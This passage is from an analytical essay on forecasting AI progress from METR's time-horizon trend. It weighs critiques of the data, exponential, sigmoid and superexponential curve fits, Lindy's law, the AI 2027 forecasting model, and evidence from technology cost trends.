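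Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 170 tasks in the original set, 97 came from the HCAST collection, including nearly all the tasks with lengths between one minute and several hours. METR used 46 groups of HCAST tasks, and Witkin identified 35 of them. Eleven of those 35 had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks. This could distort the trend's slope as well as its level, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the published answers. Witkin doesn't show that any model had memorized them, though, and METR has since added tasks.

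Witkin considers the human completion times the more serious weakness. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the HCAST tasks in the original chart, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Three people from one professional network are a poor sample of the world's software engineers. METR also paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin argues that they therefore earned more by working slowly.

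METR also offered bonuses, which make the hourly pay less perverse than it sounds. Testers who finished a task successfully got a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on it, and whoever finished fastest got a bonus of the full rate for that time. If a task takes four hours on average and a tester is paid $100 an hour, working another hour earns $100, but being fastest earns $400. A tester with a chance of being fastest therefore has good reason to hurry, but one who has already fallen behind may not.

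METR says its human times represent how long a task takes someone with little or no background in the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that errors in the human times mostly shift the line up or down and hardly change its slope.

### A 50% bar, and only in software

Marcus makes two further objections, which hold even if METR timed every task perfectly. One is that a 50% success rate ignores reliability. He notes that models have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks when the threshold is 80% success, and still more when it is 95%. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* likewise argues that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or higher.

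METR's formula gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be to meet such a standard. The best models in early 2025 had a horizon of one hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. A fourfold difference means β equals 1, so the odds of success equal h/t, the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. A task a quarter as long as that horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. For 95%, or 19 to 1, the task must be one-nineteenth as long, and for 99%, one ninety-ninth as long.

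Claude Mythos Preview's horizon shows the same fourfold drop, from 16 hours at 50% success to about 4 hours at 80%. On this curve, its horizon would be 51 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%. Reaching 16 hours at those levels would take another 4.2 and 6.6 doublings, or 17 and 27 months if each takes four months. These figures are only illustrative, because METR has too few tasks to measure horizons well at such high success rates, where a few odd failures on short tasks can change the result a lot.

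The success rate a model needs also depends on who checks its work. A model that fails half the time on day-long tasks is extremely useful if a programmer can test the result in a few minutes, but not if its mistakes reach customers or nobody can detect them. People don't always succeed at METR's tasks either.

Marcus also objects that the tasks come from software development, while AGI is supposed to be general. He doubts that Claude Mythos Preview could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its main plot points sensibly. He guesses that it would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs.

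METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude. If an important kind of work lags by a factor of 1,000, it is ten doublings behind, which is more than three years if each doubling takes four months. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, its arrival depends on these lagging domains, though AI that could automate AI research might arrive before they catch up.

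In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier post, Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to using human time to measure difficulty at all. They praised METR's care in preparing the tasks, one of which was a payment-processing program that took experts almost 24 hours, but called the premise flawed. Fithian's reanalysis showed that human time is an imperfect guide to which tasks are hard for AI. But models mostly fail at the longest tasks and succeed at the shortest, and the chart relies only on that overall pattern.

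### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The best test of how much the artificial tasks matter is how AI does on real ones. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its own research work, which it updated in November. Google released similar figures for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam used these figures to find the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then used ECI scores to estimate the 80% horizon that METR's chart would imply. The estimates were roughly 6 hours at Google, 41 times the real figure, and 9 hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure.

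Some failures at OpenAI may be caused by an ambiguous or impossible task, or by a broken tool, rather than by the model. Naam therefore raised OpenAI's figure, which works against his own conclusion. The adjustment makes the comparison with METR fairer, because METR vets its tasks before using them. He says that uncertainty about the size of the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

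OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If a typical task in each group lies at the geometric mean of its range, at 170 and 340 minutes, a logistic curve like METR's that passes through both points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's figure. The exact match is partly luck, since this extends the curve far below two hours, but his figure looks plausible.

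The chart-based side of the comparison is less well supported. METR has not measured the newest models reliably, so Naam had to convert their ECI scores into hours. The longest 80% horizon he takes from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on his assumption that five ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon beyond 4 hours.

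The gap also depends on the success rate used. The same curve through OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If the chart-based 50% horizon is again four times the 80% horizon, it is about 35 hours, and the gap is only 16-fold.

Part of the difference may come from how well the people used as a baseline know the project. METR times people who are new to it, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI groups its tasks by "the estimated time a human would take" and doesn't say how well that human knows the code. If it means one of its own researchers, the different baseline could account for up to a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about 3.3. Naam knows about this difference, and his point is that 33 and 41 are well above ten.

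OpenAI's data has problems too. In September the company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had also needed at least one human intervention. A researcher at OpenAI may change the request halfway through, whereas a person working on a METR task knows exactly what counts as finished. This makes OpenAI's figures closer to real work, but harder to interpret.

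Length is only part of what makes a task hard. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure from August to October. An average across such different work is a poor guide to how well agents do any one job.

Richard Hanania soon cited Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, replying to a critic called Mouthy Infidel. The critic had argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and another benchmark were all growing exponentially and that extending them "suggests very short timelines". Advocates can point to a different kind of evidence, METR's study of Anthropic. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes it as a sign that AI may soon fully automate its own development. The study's findings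 are compatible with Naam's, since an unreliable assistant can still speed up research.

### Does the gap stay the same?

Advocates have a good answer to most of these objections. If benchmarks overstate real ability by a constant factor k, the real horizon follows the same trend and reaches any threshold a fixed time later:

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

METR made this argument in a later version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. Naam finds a hundredfold overestimate in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI improves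 very rapidly. Even that is less than seven doublings, so an error that large may move a forecast by only about two years.

The answer fails if the gap between the benchmark horizon and the real horizon widens, because the real horizon then takes longer to double. Naam says this is happening, and his evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if METR's trend had continued. But four months is only about one doubling on that trend, so his evidence amounts to roughly one missing doubling.

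OpenAI's rates from March give a slightly longer comparison. Agents then completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Applying the same rough method to both months gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 1.4 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

For comparison, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI. At five points per doubling, that is 1.9 doublings in seven months. The gap therefore widened at both success rates. It nearly tripled at 80% but grew only slightly at 50%, where the real horizon doubled about every five months.

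The 50% row is more reliable because the measured rates lie closer to 50%. Rounding alone could move the 80% horizons by several minutes either way, enough to account for all of their growth or to hide a doubling. The tasks also changed. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level work. If the newer tasks were harder than their length suggests, the models improved more than the table shows.

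A plausible reason the 80% horizon might lag is that failure has come to depend less on how long a task is and more on what kind of work it involves. That would explain why, between March and October, success on the longer tasks rose a great deal and the curve through the two points became flatter. Agents that are bad at writing code for running finished models will fail at short tasks of that kind too, which makes an average of 80% hard to reach at any length beyond a few minutes.

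This makes a large difference to the forecast. From October 2026, the 50% horizon needs a little over six more doublings to reach month-long tasks, which would happen around May 2029 if each doubling takes five months. The 80% horizon needs about nine. If the gap between the two horizons stops widening and each doubling takes four months, the 80% horizon reaches a month in late 2029. If it keeps growing as slowly as in the table, it reaches a month around 2041. The 2041 date comes from extending a line through two uncertain points seven months apart, so it deserves no more trust than the earliest dates from METR's chart.

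## Checking whether the data fix the shape of the curve

All the forecast dates so far come from extending lines that are straight on a logarithmic axis. A popular objection is that every exponential becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows this curve, because the virus spreads faster and faster until it starts running out of people to infect.

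The objection is true, since nothing can grow exponentially forever, but it doesn't establish when the line will bend. If that happens only after AGI arrives, it won't delay AGI. A skeptic therefore needs a reason to expect the bend sooner, and past data alone can hardly provide one.

### Sigmoids look like exponentials at first

The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

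L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is rising fastest and has reached half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is nearly the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the sigmoid by this exponential gives

1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀)))

Suppose the doubling time is four months. A year contains three doublings, so a year before the inflection point, e^(k(t − t₀)) equals 1/8, and the sigmoid is 8/9 as high as the exponential, or about 11% lower. At the inflection point, it is half as high.

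| Time | Sigmoid's shortfall | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the inflection point | 1.5% | 4.1 months |
| One year before | 11% | 4.5 months |
| Eight months before | 20% | 5 months |
| Four months before | 33% | 6 months |
| At the inflection point | 50% | 8 months |
| One year after | 89% | 36 months |

METR's measurements are far too imprecise to reveal an 11% shortfall in a single model. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Even half the estimate lies inside that interval. When METR fixed a statistical mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A sigmoid would lower the recent end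 of the line by 20% eight months before its inflection point.

Fitting a curve through many models averages out some of the error, but the slope is still uncertain. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 107 to 161 days. A slowdown in doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 (about 122 days to 137) is well within that range.

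Better measurements might not be enough either. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will later slow the growth. The paper describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish them.

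People who fit sigmoids to early data also tend to place the inflection point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues studied a simulated epidemic in which the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date, until the actual inflection point arrived.

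They found the same pattern in real forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper predicted that Covid-19 would infect a total of 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

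It helps to know the curve's ceiling from a source other than the data. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task an AI model can complete.

Nguyen and Fithian note in their reanalysis of METR's data that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the straightness of its line so far is a real finding. It doesn't show that the line will stay straight, because the growth so far would look much the same with a distant ceiling as with none.

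### The Wharton sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data already showed a bend. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

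The sigmoid's better score is less decisive than it looks, because the two curves were fitted to minimize different errors. The researchers fitted the sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, while METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2 seconds, and another model 140 minutes instead of 160. In squared minutes, the error on the longer horizon counts more than 4,000 times as much as the error on GPT-2, although it is an error of only an eighth. In squared logarithms, the tenfold error on GPT-2 counts about 300 times as much as the other. A score in minutes therefore depends mostly on how well a curve matches the last few models, and it favors a curve fitted in minutes.

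The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters and METR's line only two, so it can fit the data more closely. The researchers tested both curves on the same AI models they had used for fitting, which shows how well each curve fits past data but not how well it predicts new data. They acknowledge that the fitting methods differed and that they did not test the curves on new data.

They also write that METR ruled out a near-term plateau because its own sigmoid had an inflection point far ahead. METR's stated reason in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is more modest. It expected curves with more parameters to overfit, because it had only 12 frontier models and an exponential already fitted them very well. It added that, without any sign of leveling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

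Ge and colleagues then offer a second model with a story behind it. They treat a language model's ability as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, base capability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, base capability reaches its inflection point on November 21, 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models stalled, and the combined curve happened to look exponential.

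The researchers prove a simplified version of this. The product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then more slowly after each inflection point, and levels off after the last. A technology could plausibly develop this way. But they say their model assumes no further breakthrough, so it cannot be evidence that none will come. They leave it to AI experts to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

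This model's squared error was 204, worse than the simple sigmoid's 27 but better than METR's 340. A version with exponentials in place of the two sigmoids scored 2,875, because the researchers fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks but judged it by errors in minutes. That version includes METR's kind of line as a special case, with the reasoning term shrunk to almost nothing, so fitting it to minimize errors in minutes would have given a score not much worse than METR's. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the researchers fitted each curve, as well as on its shape, and the 2,875 is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it seems.

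Later models were a fairer test of the simple sigmoid, and they exceeded its ceiling almost immediately. The researchers don't state that ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The best models had horizons of no more than about two hours in mid-2025, so the curve levels off at four hours or less. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not include, had an estimated horizon above four hours, but the interval was too wide to show that it had passed the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but that change can't easily explain horizons three or four times the ceiling.

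The two-part model did somewhat better because it stayed close to METR's long-run line until about July 2026. But that line was also too low. Starting from two hours in September 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.3 hours in February 2026, well below what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. The two-part model also predicts that growth slowed after June 2026. This is harder to check because METR's original tasks can't measure horizons that long, though its November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities.

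The researchers never claimed to know that AI had reached a plateau. They wrote that continued exponential improvement was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, repeats that aim. But the original title was a question, and the new one, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, states a firmer conclusion than their data can support. Their more modest point about fragile forecasts still holds, even though their curve does not.

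### Trends that people expected to bend

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to the sigmoid argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but he objects that people keep expecting this to happen just as they make their forecast.

He ranks the Wharton paper first in a list of such mistakes. The *World Energy Outlook* is second. Its forecasters repeatedly expected the growth in new solar power to level off, but it continued at about the same rate. Third are the United Nations' population forecasters, who kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon stabilize. South Korea's birth rate may finally have stabilized in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

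Airspeed is his example of a trend that did level off. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic reason or regulatory freedom to develop another generation. This is close to the Wharton paper's picture of several sigmoids multiplied together.

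Alexander chose his examples of failed forecasts to make a point, so they don't show how often people predict a bend too early. A list of trends that people extended too far would be just as easy to compile, and he admits that such people are easy to mock. His examples are more convincing alongside the work of Sandberg and colleagues, who explain why fitted sigmoids tend to bend too soon. That bias is a reason to distrust a bend found by fitting a curve, but not a prediction that growth will slow because of a particular shortage of money, chips or data.

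### The Lindy calculation

A trend's age might help predict when it will end, even if fitting curves can't. Alexander proposes using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within another two years.

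The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far. It will end within the next t years only if its total life is less than a + t, which means that we have already seen more than a/(a + t) of it. For a random moment, the chance of that is

P(end within t years) = t / (a + t)

With a = 7 and t = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when t equals a, so the median forecast is another seven years. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend continues for an extremely long time.

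Alexander uses geysers to show why the rule is plausible. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption in the next hour. If the sign says 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million. Those answers seem reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about geysers.

It is harder to say when an AI trend began, and the rule gives no way to choose a starting date. METR's line has been much steeper since 2024, so someone could call the current trend two years old instead of seven. The chance that it ends within another two years is then 2/4, or 50%. Counting from 2012, when the ImageNet data on algorithmic progress begin, lowers the chance to 2/16, or 12.5%.

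Advocates should at least use the same starting date for a trend's age as for its slope. Someone who takes the long record since 2019 as a sign that the trend is durable should extend it at the rate since 2019, and someone who extends the faster rate since 2024 has only two years of record behind it. Applied in May 2026 to the dates calculated earlier from METR's fits, the rule gives these chances that the trend ends too soon:

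| Trend | Before month-long tasks | Before year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, doubling every 196 days | 20% | 34% |
| Since 2024, doubling every 89 days | 25% | 43% |

The faster trend needs less time to get there, but its shorter record more than cancels the advantage.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the rule suits trends. People notice a trend because it has already lasted a long time and produced something impressive, so they don't observe it at a random moment. The rule also leaves out information we usually have. Nobody expects an 80-year-old to live to 160, because we know how long people live. Likewise, a trend that depends on ever-larger investments may be closer to its end the longer it has lasted. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such a rule can help estimate when a sigmoid will reach its inflection point if its starting date is known, but they urge caution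 and cite published criticism of the rule.

The trend could also end because AI progress speeds up. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, and a steeper line would count as a change of shape, so some of the 22% should go to a speedup. He admits that he doesn't know what the calculation's assumed distribution even means for AI. He still treats Lindy's law as the default that a skeptic without a model of AI progress must argue against. Whether he is right to do so depends on who bears the burden of proof.

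### Curves that bend upward

Some of the best-known advocates of short timelines expect the trend to curve upward rather than follow a straight line. When METR published its chart in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argued that progress should be superexponential, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. He estimated that this would lead to AGI in 2028.

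A small change of this sort has a dramatic result. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many doublings take

d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 26 months, compared with 40 if the doubling time stayed constant. Twenty doublings take 35 months instead of 80, and all the remaining doublings happen in the last five months. The date also depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 20%, the time horizon would become infinite after 20 months.

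*AI 2027* relied partly on a forecasting model with such a curve. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave superexponential growth a 45% weight. A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique in June 2025, and the forecasters replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

One of titotal's objections was that the date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds leaves the date the same, because it depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction with each doubling. The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They think doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, so if AI were much less capable, the next doubling would also take longer. In their example, the curve starts with a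 15-minute horizon and a five-month doubling time. Lowering the horizon to one millisecond moves the curve back about 20 doublings. The next doubling would then take about 40 months, and the curve would reach infinity in 33 years instead of four.

This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the claim that doublings get easier at a steady rate. Titotal's other main objection was that METR's data can't establish this. He fitted two different superexponential curves to the data, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they fit, yet one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He also drew six curves, including a sigmoid, that someone could defend with a plausible story. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive (an AI that outperforms a leading company's best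 engineers at far greater speed and lower cost) ranged from within a year to never.

The forecasters agreed with him about the many possible curves, and wrote that this part of the critique could have appeared on their own blog. They also admitted several mistakes. One was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which implied that AI assistance had once made research slower than no AI at all. Fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, and a few of the forecasters' own, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

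They kept the superexponential curve and now think it deserved more than 45% of the weight, although they planned to use a slightly gentler version in which each doubling is 8% easier than the last. With that change alone, the curve reaches infinity after 12.5 times the first doubling time instead of 10. They measure the difficulty of a doubling in effective compute, so calendar dates also depend on how fast effective compute grows.

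The forecasters say that METR's recent speed-up is weak evidence for their curve and that they rely more on two general arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would probably have an infinite horizon, since METR defines length by human working time, and no exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. But this only helps a forecaster who already expects such an AI. If month-long tasks are enough for AGI, the line doesn't have to reach infinity. If they aren't, the exponential forecast of AGI was too early, and the argument doesn't show when progress would accelerate enough to make it correct.

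They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires specialized knowledge, which differs from task to task, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require planning, breaking problems into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that learned these skills could use them in nearly any long project, which is a good reason to think that doublings might become easier at some point. But Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and METR has no reliable horizons that long, so the past data cannot confirm the part of the curve that matters most to his forecast.

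More than one explanation fits the speed-up so far. The leading horizon's average doubling time fell from about 6.3 months before the end of 2024 to about 3.4 afterward. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the average should have fallen only to about 4.2 months. A single switch to a faster exponential when companies introduced reasoning models, or noise in a few estimates, would explain the figures at least as well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR had already found a doubling time of about six months for models from 2023 and 2024 and about three months for those from 2024 alone, and warned that extrapolating from either would not be robust.

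### How much the shape changes the date

The importance of the curve's shape depends on how far away the threshold is. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and an initial doubling time of four months, three curves lead to these dates:

| Curve | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% faster | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Exponential | May 2027 | July 2028 |
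| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 334 hours | September 2027 | Never |

The sigmoid's ceiling is only an example, at twice the length of a month-long task. For any threshold T below a ceiling L, a logistic curve arrives later than the matching exponential by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − T/L))

A ceiling at twice the threshold delays the forecast by one doubling, or four months here, and a ceiling at ten times the threshold delays it by less than three weeks. So merely predicting that the curve will bend hardly changes the forecast. To rule out month-long tasks or delay them by years, a skeptic has to argue for a ceiling below the threshold or barely above it. An upward bend also matters little, since the superexponential version brings month-long tasks forward by only two months. The choice between METR's fits since 2019 and since 2024 moved the same date by 13 months.

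The shape of the curve matters enormously for year-long tasks, but METR's data up to February 2026 are almost no use for choosing it. A sigmoid falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 12 hours, it would be 4% below the exponential if the ceiling were 334 hours, and 8% below if the ceiling were 150 hours, which is too low for even a month-long task.

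## Weighing the trend against reference classes and causal explanations

METR's data fit several curves about equally well, so forecasters need other evidence to choose between them. They can look at how similar trends have turned out, and at what causes AI progress and whether those causes will last. Advocates of short timelines often call their graphs an "outside view", although they haven't compared the trend with similar past ones, as the term originally required.

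### Is a trend an outside view?

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox's own estimate, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took another eight years, and no school used it.

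The team's first estimates were an inside view, a forecast based on the particulars of the case. An outside view is based instead on how a class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock turned this into advice for forecasters. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) quotes his example of guessing whether a particular family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts from the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and only then considers what is special about this family. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, trained participants recorded which techniques they had used for each prediction, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting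 practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that using "comparison classes" was associated with greater accuracy.

By this definition, extending METR's line is an inside view, because it relies on the history of one case. Kahneman's team did the same when they extrapolated from the time their first two chapters had taken. He says this was a mistake because those chapters were easier than the rest, the team's enthusiasm was at its peak, and nobody allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles that later held them up. Taking an outside view would mean asking what happened to other technologies after several years of steady growth.

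Many people now use "outside view" more loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, complained about this in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The post lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Trend extrapolation also appears on his list of supposed inside views, if the forecaster gives a reason for choosing that trend. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

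Kokotajlo says he loves extrapolating trends. He worries that calling other methods by the same name as reference classes gives those methods a good reputation that reference classes earned. He suggests dropping the term and naming the method. If someone says "I'm extrapolating METR's trend", others can ask how well such extrapolations usually work, and for technology costs that question has a decent answer.

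### How well technology trends predict

Farmer and Lafond (2015) make the best case for trusting trendlines in *How predictable is technological progress?* They studied a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

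For every possible starting date, they then measured the trend using only the six years of data up to that date, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. METR's record, which covers models from early 2019 onward, is already slightly longer than six years.

The method worked about as well as their theory predicted. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by the same average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. The expected squared error of a forecast is then roughly

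K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, m is the length of the record in years, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and a longer record reduces it. The two are equal when a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Taking the square root gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of K:

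| Years ahead | 2-year record | 7-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels. Seven years of data is nearly as good for forecasting two years ahead, but a good deal worse for forecasting ten years ahead.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, an earlier study by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), tested six proposed laws of technological progress on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Errors again grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. The study's forecast for home solar electricity, based on data ending in 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and nearly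 30 times the bottom for 2030.

If anything, people have sometimes trusted such trends too little. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert forecasts with extrapolations for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency to overestimate it at long horizons, but for forecasts up to 11 years ahead this could easily have been chance.

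But the way they selected technologies makes the method look better than it is. They dropped 13 because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have had the whole record. The test might leave out a technology that got cheaper for six years and then stopped, which is the kind of case that worries skeptics.

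The results also apply to costs, and Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely to depart from exponential growth. For example, they noted that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, decades ahead of the International Energy Agency's most optimistic scenario. Solar has grown enormously since then, but in 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the think tank Ember, and electricity is only part of energy use. So a trend in AI spending or the number of chips may deserve less trust than a trend in the efficiency of algorithms.

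### Applying this to METR's line

Farmer and Lafond's method calculates the slope from only the first and last points of a record. The leading model's time horizon went from about 2 seconds in February 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months. If that rate continued, the time horizon would reach month-long tasks in December 2027 and year-long tasks in September 2029.

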